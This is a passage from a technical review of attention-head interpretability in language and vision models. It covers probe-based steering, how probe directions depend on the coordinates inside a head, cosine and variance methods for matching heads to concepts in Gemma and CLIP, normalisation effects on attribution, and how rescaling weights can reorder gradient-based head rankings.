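| Mistral-7B | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.102 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.036 |
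| Llama-8B | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.016 |

Tallini and colleagues found that probes can read the property from many heads but only a few heads write it strongly, and they use this to explain the difference between the last two columns. Part of the difference may also arise because they tested the probe-ranked heads only at the strengths published for inference-time intervention, while their own selection reduced fluency more. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 7.2 to 13.0 with their heads, compared with 8.2 for whole layers and 8.1 for probe-ranked heads. When the aim was to make film reviews negative, steering the probe-ranked heads worked better than whole-layer steering in two of the three models.

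*REAL* reports that inference-time intervention failed on Qwen and Llama-3.1 models, and suggests grouped-query attention as the likely cause. The toxicity results do not fit this explanation well, because the probe ranking reduced toxicity in Mistral-7B, which shares keys and values between heads, and increased it in DeepSeek-7B, which does not. Even with shared values, each head has its own output and its own block of the output projection.

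Steering random heads is a stricter test of whether the choice of heads matters. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) chooses heads by direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head directly changes the model's scores for the next token. Steering a random half of all heads worked much worse than steering the chosen heads and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering the heads that the method had rejected worked even worse, and in some settings worse than no steering. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that heads with the smallest causal effects on a task performed no better than the baselines.

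These selections are based on a head's effect on the model's output, so they provide little evidence about selections based on readability. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares the two kinds. Heads chosen because steering them disrupts attention gave consistently stronger steering than heads chosen because they separate the concept well. Steering the first group also damaged the model's general performance more, so the better choice depends on how much damage is acceptable.

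In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) compared steering through heads that separate a concept well with steering through random heads. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target number, backtracking at dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering towards correctness did not help with either set of heads. In tests on 256 problems, mean-difference directions corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, while probe directions in all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. The experiment shows that a concept may be clearly readable but offer no useful direction for steering. Because no direction worked reliably, it cannot show which selection of heads is better.

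### Probe accuracy after a change of coordinates

When a change of coordinates turns a head output $Y_h$ into $Y_h N$, a probe keeps its scores if its weights change from $w$ to $N^{-1}w$. Linear probes can therefore produce the same set of scores in both coordinate systems. Training without a penalty on the weights finds the best scores in this set, so the accuracy of the fitted probe does not change.

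A probe that can separate the training examples perfectly is an exception. The best weights are then infinitely large, and the probe that training approaches depends on the coordinates. This is unlikely to have happened in LLaMA-7B, because each probe had 128 numbers from its head with which to separate several thousand answers, and the best accuracy was 83.3%.

Many probes do have a penalty on large weights, which prevents them from fitting noise. An example from brain imaging shows why this matters. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider two measurements whose averages differ between two conditions by $\Delta = (3, 0)$. Within each condition, the measurements have the covariance matrix

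$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can treat the two measurements as the coordinates of a small head, and the conditions as true and false answers. Only the first coordinate has a different average for true and false answers. But the noise in the two coordinates is correlated, so a probe can use the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. The best weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$. If the noise is Gaussian and the answers are equally often true and false, a probe with these weights classifies 99.0% of them correctly, compared with 93.1% for a probe that uses only the first coordinate.

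Now add a penalty of strength $\lambda$. For a linear discriminant, a standard type of linear probe, the weights become

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta^T$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are proportional to $(1, 1.2)$, and the accuracy is 98.2%. Suppose we divide the second coordinate by 10 and multiply the matching row of $W_O^h$ by 10. The head's contribution stays the same, but the probe would need a weight ten times as large to use the second coordinate equally well. With the same penalty, the accuracy falls to 93.3%. A probe without a penalty would still reach 99.0%.

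A ranking of heads by penalised probes can therefore change even when the model's function does not. Li and colleagues do not say whether they used a penalty. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reimplements their method with logistic regression, to which the software library scikit-learn adds a penalty by default. The effect may be small, because a light penalty matters little with thousands of examples unless the activations are very small along some useful direction.

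### Probe weights and mean differences as directions

The weights $(1, 2)$ would make a strange steering direction because they point mostly along the second coordinate, which has the same average for true and false answers. Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter, because they extract a signal from the data, and distinguish them from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ converts it into a pattern. Here $\Sigma (1, 2)^T = (0.42, 0)^T$, which correctly points along the first coordinate.

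In language models, filters and patterns also differ. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 probes across 25 tasks to classify internal states by whether the model recovered or failed. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99.

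Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how this affects steering. They used the formula for $w_\lambda$ to move gradually from a discriminant towards the mean difference, which $w_\lambda$ approaches as $\lambda$ grows. They compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. On TruthfulQA, in three models, the best probe direction changed the preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered better. The advantage of this intermediate direction shrank or disappeared when they used the same texts for probing and steering. These experiments steered the residual stream rather than heads, but the truthfulness results agree with the comparison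 from 2023.

A change of coordinates makes the difference between the two kinds of direction exact. Suppose that a probe on a head with two coordinates has the weights $w = (1, 1)$ and that $W_O^h$ is the identity matrix. Adding the weights to the head output then adds $(1, 1)$ to the residual stream. Now let

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first coordinate of the head output doubles, so the probe's weights become $N^{-1}w = (0.5, 1)$. The output projection becomes $N^{-1}$, which halves the first coordinate again. Adding the new weights to the head output therefore adds $(0.25, 1)$ to the residual stream. The probe gives every text the same score as before, and the unsteered model gives the same answers, but the intervention pushes the residual stream in a different direction.

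In general, the shift caused by the probe weights changes from $w^T W_O^h$ to

$$(N^{-1}w)^T N^{-1} W_O^h = w^T (N N^T)^{-1} W_O^h$$

The two are equal for every $w$ and every full-rank $W_O^h$ only if $N N^T = I$, which means $N$ is a rotation. Rescaling the weights to length 1, as the method does, cannot turn $(0.25, 1)$ back towards $(1, 1)$.

The difference of means behaves differently because it is a difference between head outputs. If it is $\Delta$ in the old coordinates, it is $\Delta N$ in the new ones, so adding the difference itself shifts the residual stream by $\Delta W_O^h$ either way. But the method adds $\sigma_h \theta_h$, where $\theta_h$ is $\Delta$ divided by its length, and both the length and the standard deviation depend on the coordinates. For example, let $\Delta = (1, 1)$, and let the head outputs have variance 1 in every direction. Then $\sigma_h = 1$, and with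 $\alpha = 1$ the method adds $(0.71, 0.71)$ to the residual stream. After the same change of coordinates, the difference is $(2, 1)$, with length 2.24, and the standard deviation along it is 1.84. The output projection turns the new shift into $(0.82, 0.82)$, which has the same direction but is 17% longer. Other choices of $N$ can make it longer without limit.

Multiplying by the standard deviation protects the method against stretching a head by the same factor in every direction, since $\sigma_h$ then grows as much as $W_O^h$ shrinks. It does not protect against uneven stretching, which also changes the head's share of the total shift because all heads share one $\alpha$. If a layer contains several selected heads, the sum of their shifts can then change direction, even though each head's own shift keeps its direction.

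Sadeghi and Becker use the same distinction to transfer directions between models. They fit one linear map from the first model's internal vectors to the second's, and another in reverse. The forward map transfers a steering direction, but a probe has to be transferred with the transpose of the reverse map. If the map is a rotation, both rules give the same vector. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect.

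Three adjustments would make steering independent of the coordinates inside a head. We could add a multiple of $\Delta$ without normalising it, convert the probe's weights into a pattern, or train the probe on the head's contribution to the residual stream instead of its output. Converting to a pattern works because the new covariance matrix is $N^T \Sigma N$, so the new pattern is

$$(N^T \Sigma N)(N^{-1} w) = N^T \Sigma w$$

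which changes in the same way as a head output. As long as the weights come from a probe without a penalty, the resulting direction is the same in every version. Its size also has to be set without measuring lengths in the head's own coordinates.

### Whether the saved coordinates are special

Someone who wants to steer LLaMA-7B can reasonably ignore equivalent models, because the model she downloaded has only one set of coordinates. The shifts have a definite effect on that model, and Alpaca's improvement on TruthfulQA is real even though other weights would give an equivalent model. If the probe weights steer well in the version she has, she can use them.

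The reply does not support the further claim that the probe weights are the direction in which the head represents truth. The saved model and its rewritten copy answer every question identically, yet the same procedure finds $(1, 1)$ in one and $(0.25, 1)$ in the other. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue more generally that fixing a checkpoint does not make its coordinates "intrinsic to the represented information". They prove that two models' final internal vectors differ only by an invertible linear map if the models always give the same output scores, their last matrices have full rank, and the vectors span the whole space. Such a map preserves the set of all linear probes but not the set of probes restricted to a few coordinates, so a concept can seem readable to such a restricted probe in one version and unreadable in the other.

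Their theorem concerns the last layer, but for a head we can construct the equivalent versions directly. A better defence of the saved coordinates would be that training does not choose them arbitrarily. A penalty on the size of all weights favours a balance between the value matrix and the output projection. If trained models were perfectly balanced, the head's coordinates could still be rotated, but every step of inference-time intervention gives the same result after a rotation. The probe weights would then give a definite direction for each head, but this direction would depend on a preference for small weights, which has no known connection with truth. For the difference of means, this defence is needed only for the size that the method gives it, not for its direction.

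### Readable, used and produced

Even in fixed coordinates, an accurate probe shows only that a head's output contains information about truth, not that the head produced it. Suppose earlier layers have already added a vector $t$ to a token's residual stream whenever an answer is true. Any head that attends to that token and doesn't erase $t$ will have $tW_V^h$ in its output, and a probe may be able to read truth from it. This could happen in dozens of heads, including heads whose main function is unrelated to truth. A probe on the residual stream before the layer can show whether the information was already there, although a head can also be useful by moving it from one token to another.

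The model may also not use the information that a probe finds in a head, an objection to probing that *Causal Head Gating* (2025) raises. Later layers may not respond to the direction in which the head writes the concept, or another head may cancel it by writing the opposite vector. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers.

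*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which researchers also train the probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. This can reveal that a powerful probe has memorised its examples, though that risk is modest for a linear probe with 128 inputs. But a probe can pass this control by reading information that the model never uses.

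*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction associated with giving in and changing an answer, then removed it from the activations of three models. In one model, the direction predicted the behaviour significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.632, but removing it changed nothing. In the second, the direction scored 0.710, and removing it also had no effect. In the third, it scored 0.778, and removing it reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold score, but the results show that statistical significance is too weak a standard for choosing a direction or a head.

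A concept can also be hard to separate from everything else. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found an informative probe in the multimodal model BAGEL, but removing the probe's direction had no selective effect. Removing 16 directions harmed a control task more than the task under study.

Successful steering is better evidence that a direction matters, but it says surprisingly little about the head. At every token it changes, the intervention adds the same vector to the output of a layer:

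$$v = \alpha \sum_{h \in S} \sigma_h \theta_h W_O^h$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected heads in that layer. Adding $v$ after the attention layer, without changing the heads, would give all later layers exactly the same input. The improvement therefore shows that later layers respond to vectors like $v$, but not that the selected heads normally supply them. Each head only limits which vectors we can add through it, because its shift must lie in the subspace it writes to. This can explain why some heads work better than others for steering, even if none of them ordinarily makes the model truthful.

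Researchers can test whether a model relies on certain heads by removing their contributions and comparing the damage with that from removing other heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this for a text-copying task. Removing the selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, the study's unit of prediction error, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random selections had as large an effect. The study then subtracted the effect of the same removals on an arithmetic task. The remaining 0.139 nats fell within the range for random heads, from −0.130 to 0.163. Copying clearly depends on the selected heads, but other tasks may depend on them too.

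## Matching concept vectors to heads in language and vision models

The methods in this section score a head's contribution to the residual stream, whereas probes read the head's output before the output projection, where the coordinates are arbitrary. One method compares contributions with a concept vector in language models, and another uses words to describe them in CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

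### Ranking heads by cosine

*From Concepts to Components* starts from a concept vector $v$ in the residual stream. This can be a sparse autoencoder direction, a difference of means or, in an image classifier, the row of the final matrix for one label. Let $D$ be a set of texts or images that express the concept, and let $a_h(p)$ be head $h$'s contribution at a chosen token of $p$. The head's score is the average cosine between its contribution and the concept vector:

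$$s_h = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{p \in D} \frac{a_h(p)\, v^T}{\lVert a_h(p) \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The method keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores in the whole model and calls this set $M$ a module. To test the module, it multiplies the contributions of these heads by a number $s$, so each attention layer computes

$$\sum_{h \notin M} a_h + s \sum_{h \in M} a_h$$

Setting $s = 0$ removes the heads' contributions, $s = -1$ reverses them, and $s > 1$ amplifies them.

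The clearest result concerns French in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers of 8 heads. The concept vector came from the feature labelled "French" in a published sparse autoencoder, and $D$ contained about 100 texts that activated this feature strongly. Five of the 208 heads, all in layer 16 or later, had much higher cosines than the rest. When the researchers reversed these five and asked the model 3,188 questions in French, the share of answers in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the autoencoder direction, at the best of many strengths, lowered the share only to 3.98%.

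This is a large effect for so few heads. But the paper doesn't compare it with the effect of reversing five other heads from the same layers, so it doesn't show how much the choice of heads contributed.

### Describing CLIP's heads in words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It classifies an image by finding the text, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", whose vector is most similar to the image's. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this shared vector space to describe attention heads.

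The image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus a class token that collects information from them. A matrix $P$ maps the class token's final vector into the shared space. If $x_0$ is the token's first vector and $m_l$ is the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$, the image vector is

$$x_0 P + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} P + \sum_l m_l P$$

Every term lies in the same space as the text vectors, so the dot product of $a_{l,h} P$ with a text's vector measures how far the head moves the image's vector towards that text.

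Few of these terms matter directly. In the ViT-L version of CLIP, replacing all the MLP terms with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging the terms from the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 64 heads in the last four layers. Earlier heads can still matter indirectly, because their outputs feed into later heads.

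Their algorithm, TextSpan, chooses descriptions for one head at a time from a pool of 3,498 that ChatGPT helped to write:

1. Compute the dot product of each description's vector with the head's contribution to each image.
2. Choose the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove the chosen direction from the head's contributions and from the other descriptions.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

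Variance and cosine can lead to different labels for the same head. Suppose a head contributes $(5, 1)$ to half the images and $(5, -1)$ to the other half. Each contribution has a cosine of 0.98 with the direction $(1, 0)$, but the component along this direction is always 5, so its variance is zero. TextSpan would choose $(0, 1)$, the direction along which the contributions differ between images.

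Many of the lists have an obvious theme, such as colours for head 11 of layer 22, numbers of objects for head 10 of layer 23, and shapes for head 1 of layer 22. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) checked the descriptions with a second algorithm. For a head that TextSpan associates with letters, the two algorithms chose extremely similar texts. Other heads have lists with no common theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, may need descriptions that the pool lacks, or may only make sense together.

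They also kept only the part of each contribution that lay along the head's 60 chosen descriptions, and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy was still 72.77%. This is limited evidence for the descriptions, because each head can write to only 64 dimensions, and any 60 independent directions within them would cover nearly all of that space. The descriptions also gave higher accuracy than random directions at every size tested, from 10 to 60, which is stronger evidence.

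The removal test used Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Models tend to judge the bird by its background. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose descriptions concerned locations and replaced their direct contributions with averages. They measured accuracy in the group of images where the model did worst:

| Model | No removal | Best of five random sets | Location heads |
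|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads gave higher accuracy than removing the best random set in all three models, which supports the descriptions of those heads. But in ViT-L, removing random heads also raised accuracy by 10 points. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) likewise found heads in CLIP whose removal improves image retrieval. An improvement after removal is therefore weak evidence about a head's role without a comparison to other heads.

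### Which changes of basis the scores survive

Changing coordinates inside a head does not change its contribution, so it affects neither method. Rotating the residual stream preserves lengths and dot products, so the cosine stays the same as long as the concept vector rotates too. In CLIP, a rotation $R$ of the stream replaces $a$ with $aR$ and $P$ with $R^T P$, so the head's contribution to the shared space is still $(aR)(R^T P) = aP$. Rotating the shared space also preserves every dot product between an image and a text, provided both encoders' outputs rotate together.

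The cosine depends on whether a model stores a constant in a head's value bias or in the layer's output bias. Suppose a head contributes $(3, 4)$, of which $(0, 4)$ comes from the value bias and is the same for every input. Its cosine with $(1, 0)$ is 0.6. If we move the constant into the output bias, the head's contribution becomes $(3, 0)$ and the cosine becomes 1, although the layer computes the same function. TextSpan avoids this problem because it uses variance, which doesn't change when a constant is added.

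Gemma 2, the model in the French experiment, has a further complication. According to *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025), it normalises the sum of the heads' contributions before adding it to the residual stream. If $g$ is the vector of learned gains in this step, the layer adds

$$\frac{\sum_h Y_h W_O^h}{\mathrm{RMS}\left(\sum_h Y_h W_O^h\right)}\, \mathrm{diag}(g)$$

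where RMS is the root mean square of the vector's entries. We can reverse the sign of one column of $W_O$ and of the matching gain without changing the model. This reverses one coordinate of every contribution before the gains but not after them. A cosine with a direction in the residual stream is therefore well defined only after the gains.

The shared normalisation also changes what the intervention does. Suppose two heads supply $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ and the gains are 1. The layer adds $(0.85, 1.13)$. If we multiply the first head's block of $W_O$ by 10,000, the layer adds about $(1.41, 0.0002)$. The first head's contribution grows by only two-thirds, while the second's falls almost to zero. *From Concepts to Components* used a factor of 10,000 to amplify concepts in this model, and describes its intervention as equivalent to rescaling parts of the output projection. Applied that way,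 amplifying a head by this factor mostly removes the contributions of the other heads in its layer.

### Direction and size

A cosine measures how closely a contribution points along the concept vector, regardless of the contribution's length. The projected size, $a v^T / \lVert v \rVert$, measures how much of the concept the head writes. The two can rank heads in opposite orders. The table compares three heads using the concept vector $v = (1, 0)$ and a similar one, $v' = (0.8, 0.6)$:

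| Head | Contribution | Cosine with $v$ | Size along $v$ | Cosine with $v'$ | Size along $v'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 3 | (6, −8) | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With $v$, head 1 ranks first by cosine and last by projected size. Reversing head 1 lowers the total along $v$ only from 10.5 to 9.5. Reversing head 3 lowers it to −1.5, but also changes the total in the second coordinate from −5 to 11. A head has a high cosine if it writes little besides the concept, and a large projected size if it writes a lot of the concept.

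Averaging over texts widens the difference between cosine and size. A head that writes 10 units along $v$ on one text in ten, and tiny perpendicular vectors on the others, has an average cosine of 0.1 and an average size of 1, while a head that always writes 0.1 units along $v$ has an average cosine of 1 and an average size of 0.1.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, compared two similar ways of ranking attention heads in the language model Mistral-7B. Both used the rows of the model's final matrix that correspond to country names. The first ranked heads by the average dot product of their contributions with these rows, which depends on the size of the contributions. The second ranked heads by the fraction of the variance in their contributions that a combination of the rows could reproduce, which doesn't depend on size. The researchers then reversed the contributions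 of the top heads in each ranking and asked the model general knowledge questions.

Reversing eight or more heads from the variance ranking harmed answers about countries more than other answers. Reversing heads from the dot-product ranking harmed both kinds equally, so the heads that wrote most strongly towards country names were important here but not specific to countries. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. The variance ranking, which ignores size, had a less consistent advantage for toxic language. On one test set, reversing 8 heads reduced toxic answers to 83% of their original number with the variance ranking and 81% with the dot-product ranking. Reversing 32 heads reduced them to 49% with the variance ranking and 68% with the dot-product ranking.

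Both kinds of ranking can miss heads that cancel one another. Suppose a fourth head contributes $(-6, 0)$, reducing the layer's total along $v$ to 4.5 units. This head ranks last by both cosine and size, so a method that keeps the highest scores won't select it. But removing it would raise the total to 10.5, as large a change as removing head 3 and larger than removing head 1 or 2.

The number of heads to keep is also a choice. *From Concepts to Components* looks for a gap in the sorted cosines and keeps five heads for French and three for each image label. But the heads above the gap do not necessarily have larger effects than those below it. In the example, keeping only head 1, the best match, would leave out 95% of what the three heads write along $v$.

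The last two columns of the table show how much the match depends on the choice of concept vector. The vectors $v$ and $v'$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but head 3 writes more along $v$ than any other head and nothing along $v'$. A sparse autoencoder, a difference of means and a list of words can easily give vectors that differ this much for the same concept. We cannot determine which of them represents the concept by changing basis, because the change rotates them all together.

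### Effects that do not add up

The amounts that heads write along a vector add up exactly. Their effects on a model's output generally do not, because a final normalisation divides the whole residual stream by a factor that depends on all the contributions. Let $r$ be the final vector in the stream, $S(r)$ its normalising factor, and $w$ the direction that raises the score of a particular next token. Direct logit attribution keeps the factor fixed and credits a head that contributes $a$ with

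$$\frac{a w^T}{S(r)}$$

If we actually subtract the contribution before the normalisation, the token's score falls by

$$\frac{r w^T}{S(r)} - \frac{(r - a) w^T}{S(r - a)}$$

For simplicity, let $S$ be the length of the vector. If $r = (6, 8)$, $a = (0, 8)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the first formula gives the head a contribution of 0, and the second gives $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$. The second is negative because the head writes nothing along $w$ but makes the vector longer, so dividing by $S$ shrinks the other components' contribution along $w$.

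In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between the two formulas for every head in GPT-2 Small. On average, the difference was 49% as large as the real direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, which slightly reduced its accuracy and eliminated the difference. Because fine-tuning changed the model, exact attributions in the fine-tuned version are only indirect evidence about the original.

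The normalisation can also hide the effect of removing a head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in a token's score when an intervention in the last layer changes the head's direct effect by $\Delta$ and the normalising factor from $S$ to $S'$. If the original score is $\ell$, the change is

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \ell + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta$$

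Suppose the score is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the factor so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the score falls by only 0.31. If the ratio is 1.06, the score rises by 0.07, even though the head supported the token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the compensation that follows the removal of a head. Later layers can also compensate by changing their outputs.

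In CLIP, a change in the normalising factor has less effect on the choice of text. Multiplying an image's whole vector by a positive number doesn't change which text is most similar to it, so the change matters only through the normalisation's learned bias. Gandelsman and colleagues fix the factor at its value for the original image and, as a convention, divide the constant part of the normalisation equally among the terms.

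Some methods divide a probability among heads so that the shares add up exactly. Lu and colleagues measure how much an attention layer changes a token's probability, then divide this change among the heads in proportion to $\exp(z_h)$, where $z_h$ is the head's direct effect on the token's score. If a layer has two heads, with effects of 2 and −2, they receive 98.2% and 1.8% of the change. The second head gets a small positive share of any increase, even though it lowered the token's score.

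*IG-Lens* (2026) divides the probability exactly among layers by following the residual stream from one layer to the next. Heads in the same layer have no such order. Suppose two possible tokens start with equal scores, and two heads each raise the favoured token's score by 2 relative to the other's. The head we count first raises the favoured token's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it to 0.98. Whichever head we count first gets almost four times as much credit, although both do the same thing.

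### Scaling a whole head

Multiplying a head's contribution $a$ by $s$ changes the residual stream by $(s - 1)a$. This scales everything the head writes, so any change in the model's behaviour may be due to the concept or to something else in $a$. In *From Concepts to Components*, reversing the heads for "dog" made Gemma name the hummingbird as an animal that barks. Reversing the heads for "San Francisco" made it list New York City and London among the cities of California, so these heads seem to affect more than the name of one city. Basile and colleagues found that reversing heads chosen for handwritten digits also harmed the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

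Reversing a head also has a larger effect than removing it. Suppose the model answers in French whenever the total along a French direction exceeds 2, five heads supply 3 units, and the rest of the model supplies 4. Removing the five heads leaves 4 units, so the model still answers in French. Reversing them leaves 1 unit, so it switches to English. The fall from 85.35% to 1.66% therefore shows that the five heads can change the language of the answer, but not that the model can't answer in French without them. It also doesn't show that the heads are specific to French, because they might carry the language of the question, whatever it is. Reversing them during a conversation in Spanish would help to distinguish these possibilities.

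A more precise test would scale only the part of the contribution along $v$, and then only the rest. If the first change alters the language and the second doesn't, the concept direction is responsible. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) divide CLIP's heads in a similar way. They take the singular vectors of a head's value-output matrix, which do not depend on the coordinates inside the head, and describe each vector with a few concepts. For example, the concepts for one vector in head 8 of layer 23 include "pink red" and "scarlet reds". The algorithm favors concepts similar to those it has already chosen, which partly explains why the lists are coherent.

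Gentile and colleagues then removed the singular vectors that a language model judged to be about backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas removing the same number of random singular vectors lowered it to 45.1%. The heads therefore contain parts that can be edited separately. Setting the whole location heads to zero gave 68.0%, but the advantage over removing whole heads is less certain, because Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% by replacing whole heads with averages instead of zeros.

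Another way to limit side effects is to intervene only on some inputs. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images in which a written word misleads CLIP, such as a cat with the word "Goose" across it. They looked for heads that respond to written text and moved those heads' attention from the image patches to the class token. This improved accuracy on such images by up to 46.9% and reduced it on ordinary images by at most 1%. In a refined version, they intervene on a head only when its contribution to the class token is unusually long compared with its contributions on images without text. Rotating the model would not change which images trigger the intervention, because rotation preserves lengths. When the intervention is triggered, the head also loses any other information it would have taken from the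 patches.

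## Ranking heads by gradients

To compare heads by removing or reversing them one at a time, a researcher has to run the model again for each head. Gradients take less computation, because one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find how the error depends on each weight) gives a score for every head. Researchers use these scores to choose which heads to prune, or delete, to make a model smaller, and sometimes to argue that a head is responsible for a behaviour. In November 2026, Kim tested whether such scores stay the same when the weights change but the function the model computes doesn't.

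### How rescaling changes a score

The test multiplies a head's query weights by a positive number $c$ and divides its key weights by $c$, which leaves every prediction the same. Adding 1 to a new query weight has the same effect as adding $1/c$ to the old one, so the gradient of the loss (the network's error) with respect to the query weights is $1/c$ times its old size. For the same reason, the gradient with respect to the key weights is $c$ times its old size.

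A simple score for a head is the length of its whole gradient, with the query and key parts taken together. Let $a$ be the squared length of the key gradient in the stored model and $b$ the squared length of the query gradient. After rescaling, the score $S$ satisfies

$$S(c)^2 = a c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}$$

Suppose head 1 has $a = b = 1$ and head 2 has $a = b = 4$. Their squared scores are 2 and 8, so head 2 ranks first. After rescaling with $c = 3$, head 1 still attends to the same tokens and writes the same vectors, but its squared score rises to $9 + 1/9 \approx 9.1$, so it now ranks first.

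The squared score has a minimum of $2\sqrt{ab}$, which it reaches at $c^2 = \sqrt{b/a}$, but no maximum. We can't lower head 2 below 8, but we can raise head 1 as far as we like. Kim uses this to prove that some rescaling produces any ranking we choose. We pick a target score $t$ for each head, in the desired order and all above the largest of the heads' minimum scores. With $x = c^2$, each target gives the equation

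$$a x^2 - t^2 x + b = 0$$

which always has a positive solution.

The theorem requires at least two heads and a differentiable loss that the rescaling leaves unchanged, so the loss can't include a penalty on large weights. Both gradients of every head must be nonzero, and it must be possible to rescale each head independently. Heads that share a key matrix can't be rescaled independently, so in grouped-query attention the theorem applies to whole groups. The theorem also applies to value and output weights. Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Rescaling by factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads without changing any predictions.

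### The audit

The main experiments used public versions of four related language models (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) fine-tuned on sentence classification tasks such as judging film reviews. Each of 66 audits rescaled either the query-key or the value-output weights of one layer, with factors from 0.125 to 10 for its 12 heads. None of the audits changed the predictions.

Kim then compared the three highest-scoring heads before and after rescaling. In the median audit, only one of the three stayed in the top three. Two random sets of three heads from twelve also share a median of one head, so under this strong rescaling the typical agreement was no better than chance. The median fraction shared was also one third in an image model and in two sizes of GPT-2, and one half in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

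To see whether this matters for pruning, Kim ranked all the heads of a model together, before and after rescaling every layer, and removed the lowest 15% under each ranking. The largest difference came from ELECTRA on film reviews, where 15% was 22 of 144 heads. The two rankings agreed on 18 of the 22. Removing the 22 heads ranked lowest before rescaling gave an accuracy of 50.92%, about what guessing would give. Removing the 22 ranked lowest after rescaling gave 94.84%, close to the unpruned model's 95.18%.

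This gap is so large because the original ranking, unusually, removed all 12 heads in the last layer, while the rescaled ranking kept two of them. A few changes in a ranking can therefore determine whether a pruned model works. The case doesn't show that rescaling makes rankings worse, since here the ranking from the stored weights gave the bad result.

### Gradients of weights and gradients of masks

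Kim's criticism doesn't apply to the best-known gradient score for heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's contribution $a_h$ by a mask $\xi_h$, which is normally 1, and measure how fast the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes as the mask changes. By the chain rule, the score is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left| a_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h} \right|$$

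where the dot product runs over all tokens of a text and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. Rescaling changes neither the contribution nor the way later layers respond to it, so the score stays the same. Removing the heads with the lowest scores first, Michel and colleagues pruned up to 20% of the heads of a translation model and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss. Kim cites their work as an example of ranking heads by gradients, but also acknowledges that mask scores differ from the raw weight gradients in the audit.

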